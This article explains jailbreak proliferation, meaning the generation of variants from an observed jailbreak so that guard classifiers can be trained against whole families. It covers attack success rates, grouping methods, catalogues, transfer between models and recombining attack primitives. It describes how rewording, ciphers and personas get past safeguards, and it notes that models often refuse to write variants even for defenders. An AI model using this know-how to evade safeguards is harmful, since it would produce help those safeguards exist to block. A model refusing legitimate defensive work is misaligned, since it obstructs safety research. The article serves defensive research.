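# Jailbreak proliferation: how one jailbreak yields many variants, and how to defend against the whole family

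## Jailbreaks and why one becomes many

Jailbreak proliferation is the generation of many similar jailbreaks from one or a few known examples. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to give help that its safeguards should have refused, such as instructions for a weapon or working malicious software. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank, describes the usual form, in which the model refuses a dangerous request on its own but answers it when the user surrounds it with additional text. Anyone who finds text that works can alter it and use it with other requests, so a defender who has seen one jailbreak has to prepare for hundreds of variants. In proliferation, the defender writes those variants before attackers do and trains a defence on them.

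### Safeguards and how to score them

Safety training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. After the model has learned to write and follow instructions, the developer trains it further until it declines certain requests; Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. To correct the result, the developer has to train the model again.

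A guard is a separate classifier, usually far smaller than the model it protects. It reads the user's input, the model's output or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 1.7 billion weights that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs in its products. Developers can change a guard much faster than a model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety training of deployed models often lags the newest jailbreaks by months, and that a separate classifier can follow them far more closely. Most work on proliferation therefore adjusts the guard rather than the model. Anthropic lists access controls and after-the-fact monitoring as further layers around the guard and the model.

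Testers measure such a defence by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that draw a harmful answer from the defended system. To compute it, they turn each harmful request on a list into a jailbreak and send it to the system. A judge, which may be a person or another language model, then scores each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. The ASR is the mean of these scores, so if 30 of 100 attempts score 1, the ASR is 0.30, or 30%.

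*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that that recipe leaves a good deal open. Some testers try each request once, while others try it many times and record a success if any try works. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request with a 1% chance of getting through on each try therefore has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries, the number used in one study the researchers re-examined. The researchers also sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to an older Meta model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful, though some requests were so mild that answering them broke no sensible policy.

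The judge makes mistakes too. On average, the measured success rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are still 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems.

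A guard that blocked every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so testers also report a benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defended system refuses. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured this rate on WildChat, an open collection of real questions to ChatGPT, with inappropriate content filtered out. Developers knowingly accept some of these refusals. One version of Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals by 0.38%, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes guards that the company set to block some requests it knew were probably harmless.

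### Strategy, wording and request

A jailbreak has a strategy, a wording and a request. The strategy is the idea that makes it work. The wording is the text that carries out the idea, in any language or encoding. The request is what the user wants and should not get.

In a harmless example, a bookshop's chatbot is instructed never to reveal how a novel ends. A customer discovers that it refuses to answer a direct question but reveals the ending when the question is disguised as a form to fill in.

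| | Strategy | Wording | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed jailbreak | Disguise the question as a form | A library catalogue card | Ending of a detective novel |
| Variant, reworded | Disguise the question as a form | A publisher's data sheet, in French | Ending of a detective novel |
| Variant, new request | Disguise the question as a form | A library catalogue card | Ending of a romance |
| Variant, both changed | Disguise the question as a form | A publisher's data sheet, in French | Ending of a romance |
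| Not a variant | Approach the ending by small steps over a long chat | Casual talk about the plot | Ending of a detective novel |

Twenty forms and fifty novels make a thousand different texts that all exploit the same weakness in the chatbot. A variant is a jailbreak derived from another, with the same strategy but different wording, encoding or request. A family is all the variants that share a strategy. The last row of the table belongs to a different family, even though the customer wants the same ending.

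Piet and colleagues instead divide a jailbreak into an exploit, the reusable text that gets the model to comply, and a payload, the harmful request. The most popular jailbreak on one sharing site in June 2023 ended in a placeholder, which users replaced with their payload. This division is useful for tracking a text as it spreads, but it doesn't separate an exploit's strategy from its wording, and people reword exploits as readily as they swap payloads.

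Jailbreaks differ in how many requests they work with. A universal jailbreak works across most of the requests a safeguard should block. A narrow one unlocks a specific behaviour and little else, so its variants come mainly from rewording.

The line between a jailbreak's strategy and its wording is partly a matter of choice. Peng and colleagues tested an attack that hides the request in a cipher, and they treat a switch to another cipher as an unseen variant of the same strategy. Someone who defined the strategy as the use of one particular cipher would count the two ciphers as separate families.

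In the bookshop, a filter that stores the first jailbreak and blocks exact copies of it stops one text in a thousand. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tested a similar case on a real system. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT resisted most of the jailbreaks they had gathered online, with an ASR below 0.1 for 71% of them, so they inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. When they changed 1% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks, the ASR rose from 0.477 to 0.517. It rose to 0.778 with 5% of the words changed and to 0.857 with 10%. In a jailbreak of average length for their collection, 5% is about twenty words. These figures do not prove that the safeguard matched exact text, since OpenAI had not disclosed how it worked, but it evidently depended heavily on wording.

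Trained guards are less brittle than a list of forbidden texts, but rewording can still change their ratings. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a small language model paraphrase answers without changing their meaning, then tested six openly available guards on the paraphrases. The paraphrases were not designed to fool the guards. Even so, among answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard, had at least one paraphrase that the same guard rated safe. Several of the percentages are round (50, 60, 75), which suggests that few answers had been confidently rated unsafe. The test also used models' answers rather than users' prompts, so the numbers do not carry over directly to jailbreaks.

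### Why variants multiply

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why rewording a jailbreak can work. The first is that a model learns its general abilities from far more text than it learns to refuse from, so it can understand a request in many forms that it never learned to refuse. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it as overfitting, in which safety training fits the patterns in its own data and fails on unknown ones. The second reason is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a jailbreak can bring these goals into conflict. The conflict does not depend on any particular phrase, which may be part of why a strategy can keep working after specific wordings of it stop working.

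Much of the proliferation comes from people copying jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues traced the jailbreaks in their collection to 803 user accounts. Most users shared only one jailbreak, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. On the sharing site that Piet and colleagues studied, users voted jailbreaks up or down, and the ones that worked rose to the top of the page, where anyone could copy them.

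When a jailbreak is blocked, attackers change it again. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) follows successive versions of DAN, a famous jailbreak. As OpenAI began banning older versions, users altered them until they worked again, and the newest version in the study succeeded in all 200 attempts. The study tested an early ChatGPT, and models have since become much harder to break, but attackers still modify jailbreaks that get blocked. They can also recombine parts of jailbreaks. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI composed jailbreaks from a pool of small reusable building blocks.

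Language models have made variants easy to produce. Pinneri and Louizos generated their paraphrases with a model of 4 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. An attacker can ask such a model for fifty rewordings of a prompt that a guard has blocked, and a defender can do the same with a prompt that got through. Ming and colleagues generate about 4,000 training samples for each new threat, half of them harmful and half harmless, and have an updated guard in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human work. The manual process this replaced took 40 to 90 hours. Attackers benefit more than defenders, since an attacker needs only one variant that passes, while a defender has to block the whole family and still let harmless users through.

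### The term and its neighbours

In 2023, Shen and colleagues wrote that jailbreaks "quickly proliferated" on Reddit and Discord, using the word in its everyday sense. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues, from Anthropic, New York University and the research training programme MATS, made "jailbreak proliferation" a technical term for a step in building a defence. A language model reads an observed jailbreak and writes more in the same manner, aimed at other harmful requests. Developers then use the results, along with harmless queries, to adapt the defence. Peng and colleagues class this as data augmentation, the old practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its examples.

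Jailbreak proliferation is easy to confuse with automated red-teaming, in which a language model attacks a system to find its faults. The methods can be much the same, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, but proliferation aims to produce near-copies of a known jailbreak. Red-teamers consider a near-copy a wasted attempt because they are looking for novel and diverse attacks.

Adversarial training is something else again: the developer trains a system on attacks so that it resists them, often before release and with whatever attacks the red-teamers have found by then. Peng and colleagues start later, with attacks that turn up once the system is in use. In practice developers mix the approaches. In December 2025 OpenAI described how its own automated red-teaming had uncovered a new class of attacks on the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and how it answered with an adversarially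 trained model as part of what it called a rapid response loop. (The attacks were prompt injections, in which the hostile instructions sit in material that the agent reads, such as a web page.)

### From resisting everything to responding quickly

Peng and colleagues introduced proliferation as part of an approach they called rapid response, in which developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and block the whole class after seeing a few examples. Proliferation turns those few examples into many variants, which developers can use to block the rest of the class. Until then, defenders had mostly tried to build a fixed system that would resist every jailbreak, but attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of their release. Computer vision has a similar problem, where small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and a decade of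 research and thousands of papers had brought little progress. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the best rapid response defence, after one example of each strategy, cut the ASR more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on modified ones.

Rapid response works only if someone notices the jailbreak early, the developer updates the defence before misuse spreads, and society can absorb the failures in the meantime. Peng and colleagues concede that rapid response alone may not be enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

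Developers now aim to detect new jailbreaks and keep improving their defences, while still trying to make their systems harder to break. Anthropic said it planned to do both when it activated stricter protections in May 2025, because it expected new jailbreaks to appear. A year later it wrote that making any model fully robust was "probably impossible". Fixed defences have had mixed results. According to CNAS, an Anthropic defence had undergone more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming by January 2026 without a universal jailbreak being found, but in April the UK's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

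## Grouping jailbreaks into families and cataloguing them

When a jailbreak succeeds, the defender has to decide which other jailbreaks belong to the same family. If the family is too narrow, variants generated from the example will be little more than copies, and if it is too broad, a fix will seem to cover attacks that it does not stop. Researchers group jailbreaks by comparing their texts, judging their strategies, measuring their effects inside the target model, or checking whether the same fix blocks them. These methods often group the same jailbreaks differently.

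### Deciding whether two jailbreaks belong together

Comparing texts takes fewer resources than any other grouping method. Shen and colleagues compared every pair of the 1,405 jailbreaks they had gathered online by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They linked any two whose similarity exceeded 0.5, where 1 means identical, and used an algorithm to find 131 densely linked groups.

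This method catches copies and light edits but misses variants that have been changed more heavily. "DAN" is among the top ten keywords of four of the 11 largest groups, so edit distance apparently split up jailbreaks built around the same persona. Encoding defeats the method completely. In ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, "ending" becomes "raqvat", which shares no letters with the original. Ciphers are common in jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who attacked deployed systems, and 19 of the 28 use a cipher.

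Software can also compare texts by meaning. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. This helps match paraphrases but can also group jailbreaks with harmless text. When Shen and colleagues compared their prompts this way, most jailbreaks were close to harmless prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character.

A person or a language model can instead read the jailbreak and name its strategy. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students in Rome attack a small Italian model and labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations by hand. They sorted techniques into seven families, and a conversation could have several labels: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals and data poisoning. Rewording a jailbreak doesn't change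 labels like these, and an encoded variant can get the same label as its original once decoded.

Getting people to agree on the labels is difficult. In this scheme, a user who falsely claims to be the system's administrator could be labelled as escalating privileges or as persuading by authority. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, offers decision rules for such cases and has analysts label what the attacker is trying to achieve, so two attacks with no words in common can get the same label. But the attacker's aim includes what they request, so McHugh's labels would separate two jailbreaks that use the same strategy to obtain different things, and a defender generating variants wants those two grouped together.

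Researchers with access to a model's internals can compare how jailbreaks change its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads a prompt. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) recorded a middle layer's activations for harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, and subtracted one from the other. The differences clustered by type of jailbreak. Even machine-optimised gibberish that was different for every request formed a cluster, so the method can recognise a family whose members share no readable text.

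Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MechAudit-40*, did this on a larger scale, with 40 attack methods in eight categories and 100,000 pairs of attacked and clean runs on five open models. They withheld one method at a time and trained a classifier on the rest. The classifier put the withheld method in the right category 82.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But the categories depend partly on where an attack enters the system, so the classifier may have picked up obvious differences, such as a long conversation or a poisoned document, rather than a common reason why the attacks work. The layer with the largest change also varied between models, so testers have to recalibrate for each one. And a change in activations shows that the model received an attack, but the attack may still have failed.

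Defenders most need to know whether the same fix blocks two jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues averaged the activation differences for one type of jailbreak into a "jailbreak vector" and subtracted it while the model was answering. They tested each vector on many types of jailbreak that had previously worked. On each of the four models, every vector left an average of at most 14% of them working, and several left none. A random vector of the same size left 57% to 71% working. *BASIS* (2026) reports a similar result for prompt injection, where a small classifier trained on one model's internals recognised six types of attack after learning from only one type.

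Taken at face value, these results would put gibberish strings and role-play in the same family, making that family too broad to generate variants from. Ball and colleagues also left out jailbreaks that use ROT13 or Base64 encoding, so their result does not cover the variants that are hardest to match by text.

Which jailbreaks belong to the same family also depends on the fix. A filter that matches exact text puts every jailbreak in its own family, while a filter that recognises weapon instructions in the output groups all the jailbreaks that ask for them, whatever their strategy. Often a fix works only partly. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that rebuilds each request from a structured summary and checks whether anything was lost. It cut the attack success rate from 15.2% to 0.1% on attacks that hide the request in code-like structures, but only from 29.3%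 to 10.0% on a general jailbreak benchmark.

A shared strategy is still the best test of whether jailbreaks belong to the same family when studying proliferation. Text similarity is useful for removing copies, and testing a fix can show afterwards whether a family was too broad or too narrow.

### What catalogues contain and how people built them

Shen and colleagues built an early catalogue of jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. About nine in ten of the groups in it had fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, these small groups appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger groups appeared in seven places, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that the larger groups spread further and lasted longer because people copy and alter jailbreaks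 that work and drop those that don't.

Groups of jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One group took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another to keep it off public platforms. A catalogue's first date for a jailbreak may therefore be months after people began using it.

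*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) drew on logs of real chatbot conversations. From those that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, the researchers kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the rest, naming new tactics where needed, and produced 105,438 mentions of tactics. Because very different names often described the same tactic, the researchers grouped the mentions by definition into 5,688 clusters.

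The main finding was that ordinary users, whom nobody had asked to break the system, used a wider range of tactics than existing jailbreak collections contained. This is partly because the logs held more prompts than the other collections, the largest of which had only 1,400. The average prompt in the logs combined about six tactics, slightly fewer than the average in a collection of 666 known jailbreak templates.

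A catalogue's sources affect which jailbreaks it contains. The early collections from public websites consist mostly of personas and fictional settings, while ciphers dominate the set from professional testers. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the academic literature instead. It selects 17 representative attacks and tests them side by side, because earlier papers had tested attacks in isolation. A defender who relies on only one of these sources will probably miss whole families.

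### Jailbreaks as combinations of reusable parts

If a typical jailbreak combines six tactics, a catalogue of whole jailbreaks will soon fill up with combinations of the same few ideas. FAR.AI catalogues the parts instead. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* lists 67 "primitives", most of them adapted from public sources:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone;
- 21 augmentations, such as a persona or a false claim of authority;
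- 17 transforms, which encode the text or turn it into another medium;
- 6 follow-ups, sent after the model's first answer.

The parts combine into more than 100 million valid jailbreaks. In this scheme, the core strategy determines the family and the encoding is one more part, so an encoded jailbreak stays in the same family as its original.

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak parts and 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer chose. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's included 385 and 231. Neither set contained one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On Grok and Gemini, the expert and the random search did best in the same fields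 (a rank correlation of 0.93). The expert apparently exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, mainly by leaving out parts that rarely help.

New arrangements of known parts were enough to break two leading models. It is less clear whether most new jailbreaks are recombinations of old ones, because FAR.AI built its attacks from parts in the catalogue. A proper test would count how many of the jailbreaks discovered after the catalogue closed consist entirely of parts already in it. The results for the two stronger models don't answer this question either, since FAR.AI tried only 1,500 combinations and left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

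### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

A jailbreak found on one model often works on others. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models. Twenty had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 50% on six or more models, and 13 reached 70% on six or more. No attack exceeded 90% on more than eight models.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what determines whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another. They applied 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests and had 20 open models answer each of the 10,329 resulting prompts ten times. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the first model by its mean score across the ten answers, and counted it as a success on the second if any answer scored at least 0.5.

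To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations were closest to it in each model. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

which is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none. The more similar the models, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Prediction was never poor between highly similar models, though it was also good between some dissimilar ones.

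Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. The two became more similar, and jailbreaks made for the imitator worked better on the model it had imitated. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, as well as gaps in safety training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the experiment covered only three pairs of models, and imitation may have passed on traits other than how a model represents text.

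This result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that the largest internal changes occur in different layers of different models. The neighbour measure depends only on which texts a model treats as alike, not on how it encodes them.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared 82 models by their answers alone. Models that answered alike tended to be similarly easy to jailbreak, even when the comparison used only harmless prompts. One of the paper's two judges was crude. It counted any answer of ten or more characters as a success unless the answer contained one of 30 refusal phrases, but its success rates closely matched the other judge's. When a jailbreak works on one model, a defender should therefore first test models that answer similarly, including any trained on that model's answers.

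### What a useful entry records

An entry should allow someone else to recognise the jailbreak's relatives and retest it later. In the bookshop example, the entry for the French version of the disguised question might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Disguise the question as a form |
| Parent | The library catalogue card |
| Changes from parent | Publisher's data sheet; French |
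| Dates | First seen 3 March; blocked 9 March |
| Models affected | Spring version, 14 of 20 attempts; summer version, 1 of 20 |
| Request types | Works for detective novels and romances; untested on plays |
| Fix | Guard retrained on variants of the form; also blocks the parent |

McHugh proposes a more detailed record of an attack's structure, with seven components. Five describe the text, including how it hides and how it gets past a refusal, and the other two describe how it enters the system and how results get out. A direct jailbreak usually needs only a harmful request and a way past the refusal, so most of the other fields can stay empty. The record has no field for the parent jailbreak, the date or the fix, so a defender would have to add them. McHugh recommends recording a range of success rates instead of a yes or no, because answers vary between tries.

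The model's version and the type of request belong in the catalogue entry because a new version may fix one problem and leave others. In FAR.AI's tests with expert-chosen combinations, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons and Grok 4.5 had none, but in the other four fields Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. An entry marked only "fixed in Grok 4.5" would have been wrong for most requests. The parent jailbreak listed in an entry is often a guess, since similar wording and an earlier date suggest that one jailbreak came from another but don't prove it.

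### How coarse a family should be

Existing schemes range from three groups to several thousand:

| Source | What they sorted | Basis | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Published attacks | Mostly how attackers produce them | 3 |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Jailbreak techniques | How they get past safeguards | 7 |
| Guo and colleagues | 40 attack methods | Point of entry and method | 8 |
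| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Request-carrying primitives | Core strategy | 23 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 jailbreaks | Similar text | 131 |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 105,438 mentions of tactics | Similar definitions | 5,688 |

The broadest groups help little in generating variants. One of Yin and colleagues' three groups covers every jailbreak that attackers find by automated search, including both gibberish and fluent prose, and an example of one kind gives little idea of how to write the other. If jailbreaks were instead split into thousands of clusters, many families would have only one or two members, and a defence fitted to such a family might learn the wording of those examples instead of their strategy.

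FAR.AI's core strategies seem closest to the right level of grouping. A defender can check whether a family is grouped correctly by generating variants from one member, fitting a defence to them and testing it on the other members. If the defence fails on some, the family should probably be split, at least for that defence. A scheme with several levels, like the one Giarrusso and colleagues use, lets the defender store the detailed label and choose the level later.

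### What deduplication does to the counts

How jailbreaks are grouped also changes how many there seem to be. *WildTeaming at Scale* compared automated attack methods on Vicuna, a small open model from 2023. When one success per request was enough, three methods had success rates between 89% and 94%. The researchers then measured how often each method found at least one, two, three, four and five distinct jailbreaks within 30 tries, and averaged the five rates. They counted two jailbreaks as distinct if their embeddings had a similarity below 0.75. The scores fell to 88%, 60% and 19%. A method that always finds one jailbreak and never a second would score 20%, so the weakest method was producing near-copies of a single success.

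FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* discounts near-copies without having to decide which to delete. For two jailbreaks u and v, it first sets aside any primitives that every jailbreak in the pool shares. The overlap ρ(u, v) is then the number of remaining primitives they have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. If each jailbreak has a weight w, which reflects how likely it is to pass the tests for a universal jailbreak, the effective number of distinct jailbreaks is

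N = (Σ w)² / Σ w(u) w(v) ρ(u, v),

where the lower sum runs over all pairs, including each jailbreak paired with itself. Ten equally weighted jailbreaks with nothing in common count as 100/10 = 10, and ten with identical parts count as 100/100 = 1. If every two of them share half their parts, the result is 100/55, or about 1.8.

That is a severe discount, and whether it is fair depends on the question being asked. The formula treats two jailbreaks that share a persona and an encoding as partial copies, even if their core strategies differ and they may need different fixes. Near-copies also help an attacker if a guard blocks some and misses others. Reporting both the raw count and the number of families is safest. Near-copies also distort test scores when some fall in the training data and others in the test set.

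### The risk of publishing entries

A catalogue that helps defenders recognise a family can also help attackers extend it. Shen and colleagues published their data because they thought developers and researchers needed to know about the problem. Their jailbreaks were already public, and one of the most effective had been online for more than 240 days, so publication gave attackers little they couldn't find themselves. Shen and colleagues also notified five organisations, but only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper.

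FAR.AI was more cautious, sending the full report to the developers first and then publishing a version without the operational details. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request those details.

Removing the prompt text lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. McHugh recommends that defenders share structured records instead of prompts, and notes that they can find new attacks to test by looking for combinations missing from the records. An attacker could do the same. FAR.AI found its sources useful mainly for their mechanisms, which it put into new wording because developers patch well-known texts. *Jailbreak Foundry* shows that an automated system can turn published papers into working attacks. A clear description of a strategy may therefore be enough to recreate the attack.

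Because jailbreaks transfer between models, a catalogue entry remains unsafe to publish while similar models are vulnerable, even if one developer has fixed the problem. A reasonable compromise is to notify the developers of those models too, give them time to respond, and then publish the general strategy, the dates and the type of fix. The catalogue's maintainers can share the exact text, the most effective combinations and the success rates for each model only with people who defend or test the systems.

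## Generating variants of an observed jailbreak

A guard trained on a single jailbreak may learn only its phrasing or its topic, and miss the next variant. Developers of image classifiers have long eased a similar problem by adding flipped and cropped copies of their training photographs, which keep their labels because a mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat. Proliferation applies the same idea to jailbreaks by generating variants of an observed one and labeling them all "harmful".

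### From one example to a thousand

Peng and colleagues start with one successful jailbreak and a list of other harmful requests. They give the jailbreak and one of the requests to a proliferation model, the language model that writes the variants. The model briefly states the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new jailbreak that applies the same strategy and structure to the request. They make 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread evenly across the requests, so no single topic dominates the training data. With 100 requests, each would get ten variants.

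In the bookshop example, the proliferation model would read the library catalogue card, recognize that the customer had disguised a question as a form, and write similar forms to get the endings of other novels.

Peng and colleagues give the model only one observed jailbreak at a time, even when the defender has collected more, because they assume that a defender can't tell which jailbreaks belong to the same family. A defender who has already grouped jailbreaks into families could give the model several from the same family at once. That might make it easier to separate the strategy from the wording, but the experiments did not test this.

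For jailbreaks that span several turns, the proliferation model writes the whole conversation, including the target model's replies. If the observed conversation exceeds the proliferation model's input limit, the procedure removes turns from the beginning until the rest fits. When a jailbreak escalates gradually, this removes the harmless opening and keeps the turns where the harm appears, so the variants may escalate faster than the original. The guard in these experiments instead removed text from the middle of overlong inputs, so the two models could receive different parts of the same long attack.

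### The defender's choices

Two systems from 2026 differ at almost every step. One is the Sangfor guard that Ming and colleagues describe. The other, from *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), pairs an attack generator with a guard and trains the guard on the generator's output.

| | Peng and colleagues | Ming and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One jailbreak per strategy | At least 30 examples and a written description | 50 strategies, later 200 |
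| Proliferation model | One, with 70 billion weights | Three large models | One, with 7 billion weights |
| Harmful variants | 1,000 attempts per strategy | About 2,000 per threat | 25 in each of 20 rounds |
| Harmless examples | Ordinary questions to ChatGPT | Mostly harmless requests in the attack's form | Harmless requests, both plain and disguised |
| Check that variants work | None described | A model judges the text | Trials of strategies on a small model and of prompts on the guard |

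The proliferation model has to comply with requests to write jailbreaks, but safety training makes many models refuse, even when a defender asks. Peng and colleagues had to take steps to prevent refusals. Ming and colleagues use three models because each one alone refused too often and because three produce more varied text. The model also has to write well in the jailbreak's language. Ming and colleagues' system failed on one of the 15 new threats that arose at Sangfor over two months, an attack in a language with little training data. They attribute the failure to the proliferation models, which write poorly in such languages.

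Peng and colleagues found that their best defence improved with a more capable proliferation model, and improved far more with a larger number of variants. The counts in the table are hard to compare, though, because Qi and colleagues look for prompts that the current guard misclassifies, and training on twenty-five of those may improve a guard more than training on several hundred that it already blocks.

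A defender must also decide whether to keep only the variants that still work. Peng and colleagues apparently kept nearly everything. Their training data held about 6,000 jailbreaks for six strategies, but about 5,000 for GPT-4o, on which one of the six had never worked. Testing each variant on the target model would catch many failures, but it produces harmful answers that someone has to store or delete. Filtering out the failures also loses variants that might work on the next version of the model. A guard should block failed attempts anyway, since the user is asking for the same thing as in a successful one.

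If a defender uses a judge to select successful variants, a different judge should score the finished defence. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attack-writing models and guard models against each other, uses one classifier to pick out successful attacks during training and reserves a second for reporting results. With a single judge, variants that merely exploit its mistakes would count as successes in both training and evaluation.

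### How variants fail

Peng and colleagues report many unfaithful variants and print two that kept the form of the attack but lost the harmful request. In one, the proliferation model kept the encoding but turned a request to break into a network into a muddled question about building a device to ensure secure access. In the other, a request for bomb-making instructions became a request for a homemade device to warn the neighbourhood in an emergency.

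Even a variant that they present as faithful departs from its assigned request, which was about identity theft. The text asks about encouraging suicide instead. The label "harmful" is still correct, so this variant would not mislead a guard, but it shows that an even spread of assigned requests doesn't guarantee an even spread of topics in the finished data.

Variants can also lose the strategy that made the original jailbreak work. In a test of a defence that compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) had a model replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreaks, for up to 20 rounds, until they no longer resembled the stored ones. Only 1.4% of the reworded jailbreaks succeeded against the defended system, compared with 4.9% of the originals. The substitutions may have damaged whatever made the jailbreaks effective. Lighter rewording can still get a jailbreak past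 a filter. When Shen and colleagues changed up to 10% of the words in jailbreaks aimed at ChatGPT, the reworded versions succeeded more often than the originals.

These failures harm a classifier in different ways. Suppose a variant in the bookshop example still uses the catalogue card but asks how many pages the novel has. If it enters the training data as "harmful", the guard learns to block catalogue cards regardless of the request. A variant that asks for the ending in plain words has lost the strategy, but its label is correct. It takes up space in the training data and adds little new information, but it doesn't teach the guard anything false.

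A generator that also writes harmless examples can cause the opposite error. If one of those examples contains a real request for harm, the guard learns to let such requests through. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes both effects in guard training data, where wrong "unsafe" labels cause needless refusals and wrong "safe" labels cause missed risks.

Labels are often wrong even in data that nobody generated for this purpose. *Protect* (2025), a guard for business systems, used a stronger model to check its training labels, and the model changed about 21% of them. Most of the corrections removed an "unsafe" label from harmless text.

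The bad variants seem to have done little harm to the best defence in Peng and colleagues' tests, since it refused hardly any more harmless questions than before. But the tests measured refusals on ordinary questions to ChatGPT, few of which look like jailbreaks. A defence that had learned to block every role-play or every encoded text could still have done well.

### Checking fidelity, diversity and duplicates

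*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) recommends treating all labels on generated examples as weak until someone has cleaned the data. For jailbreak variants, this requires checking whether each request is still harmful and whether it still uses the original jailbreak's strategy.

Qi and colleagues give each variant the label of the prompt it came from, and use a 31-billion-parameter model, much larger than the one that wrote the variant, to compare the requests in the two prompts. The larger model drops the variant if the task has changed or become vague, or if the correct label is now different. It also drops a harmful variant that adds operational details missing from the original, so that the generator doesn't make the data more dangerous than its source.

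Ming and colleagues check both the harmful and the harmless examples they generate. For each new threat, Sangfor's security staff describe what counts as the technique and what doesn't. For a jailbreak that recasts requests in classical Chinese, they exclude modern sentences with a few archaic words and texts that a reader could reasonably take for a harmless discussion of history. A model turns each description into two sets of judging instructions, one for finding harmless text among the examples labelled harmful and one for finding disguised harm among those labelled harmless. A general question such as "is this harmful?" works badly because the two kinds of example can share almost all their words. Samples that fail go back to the generator.

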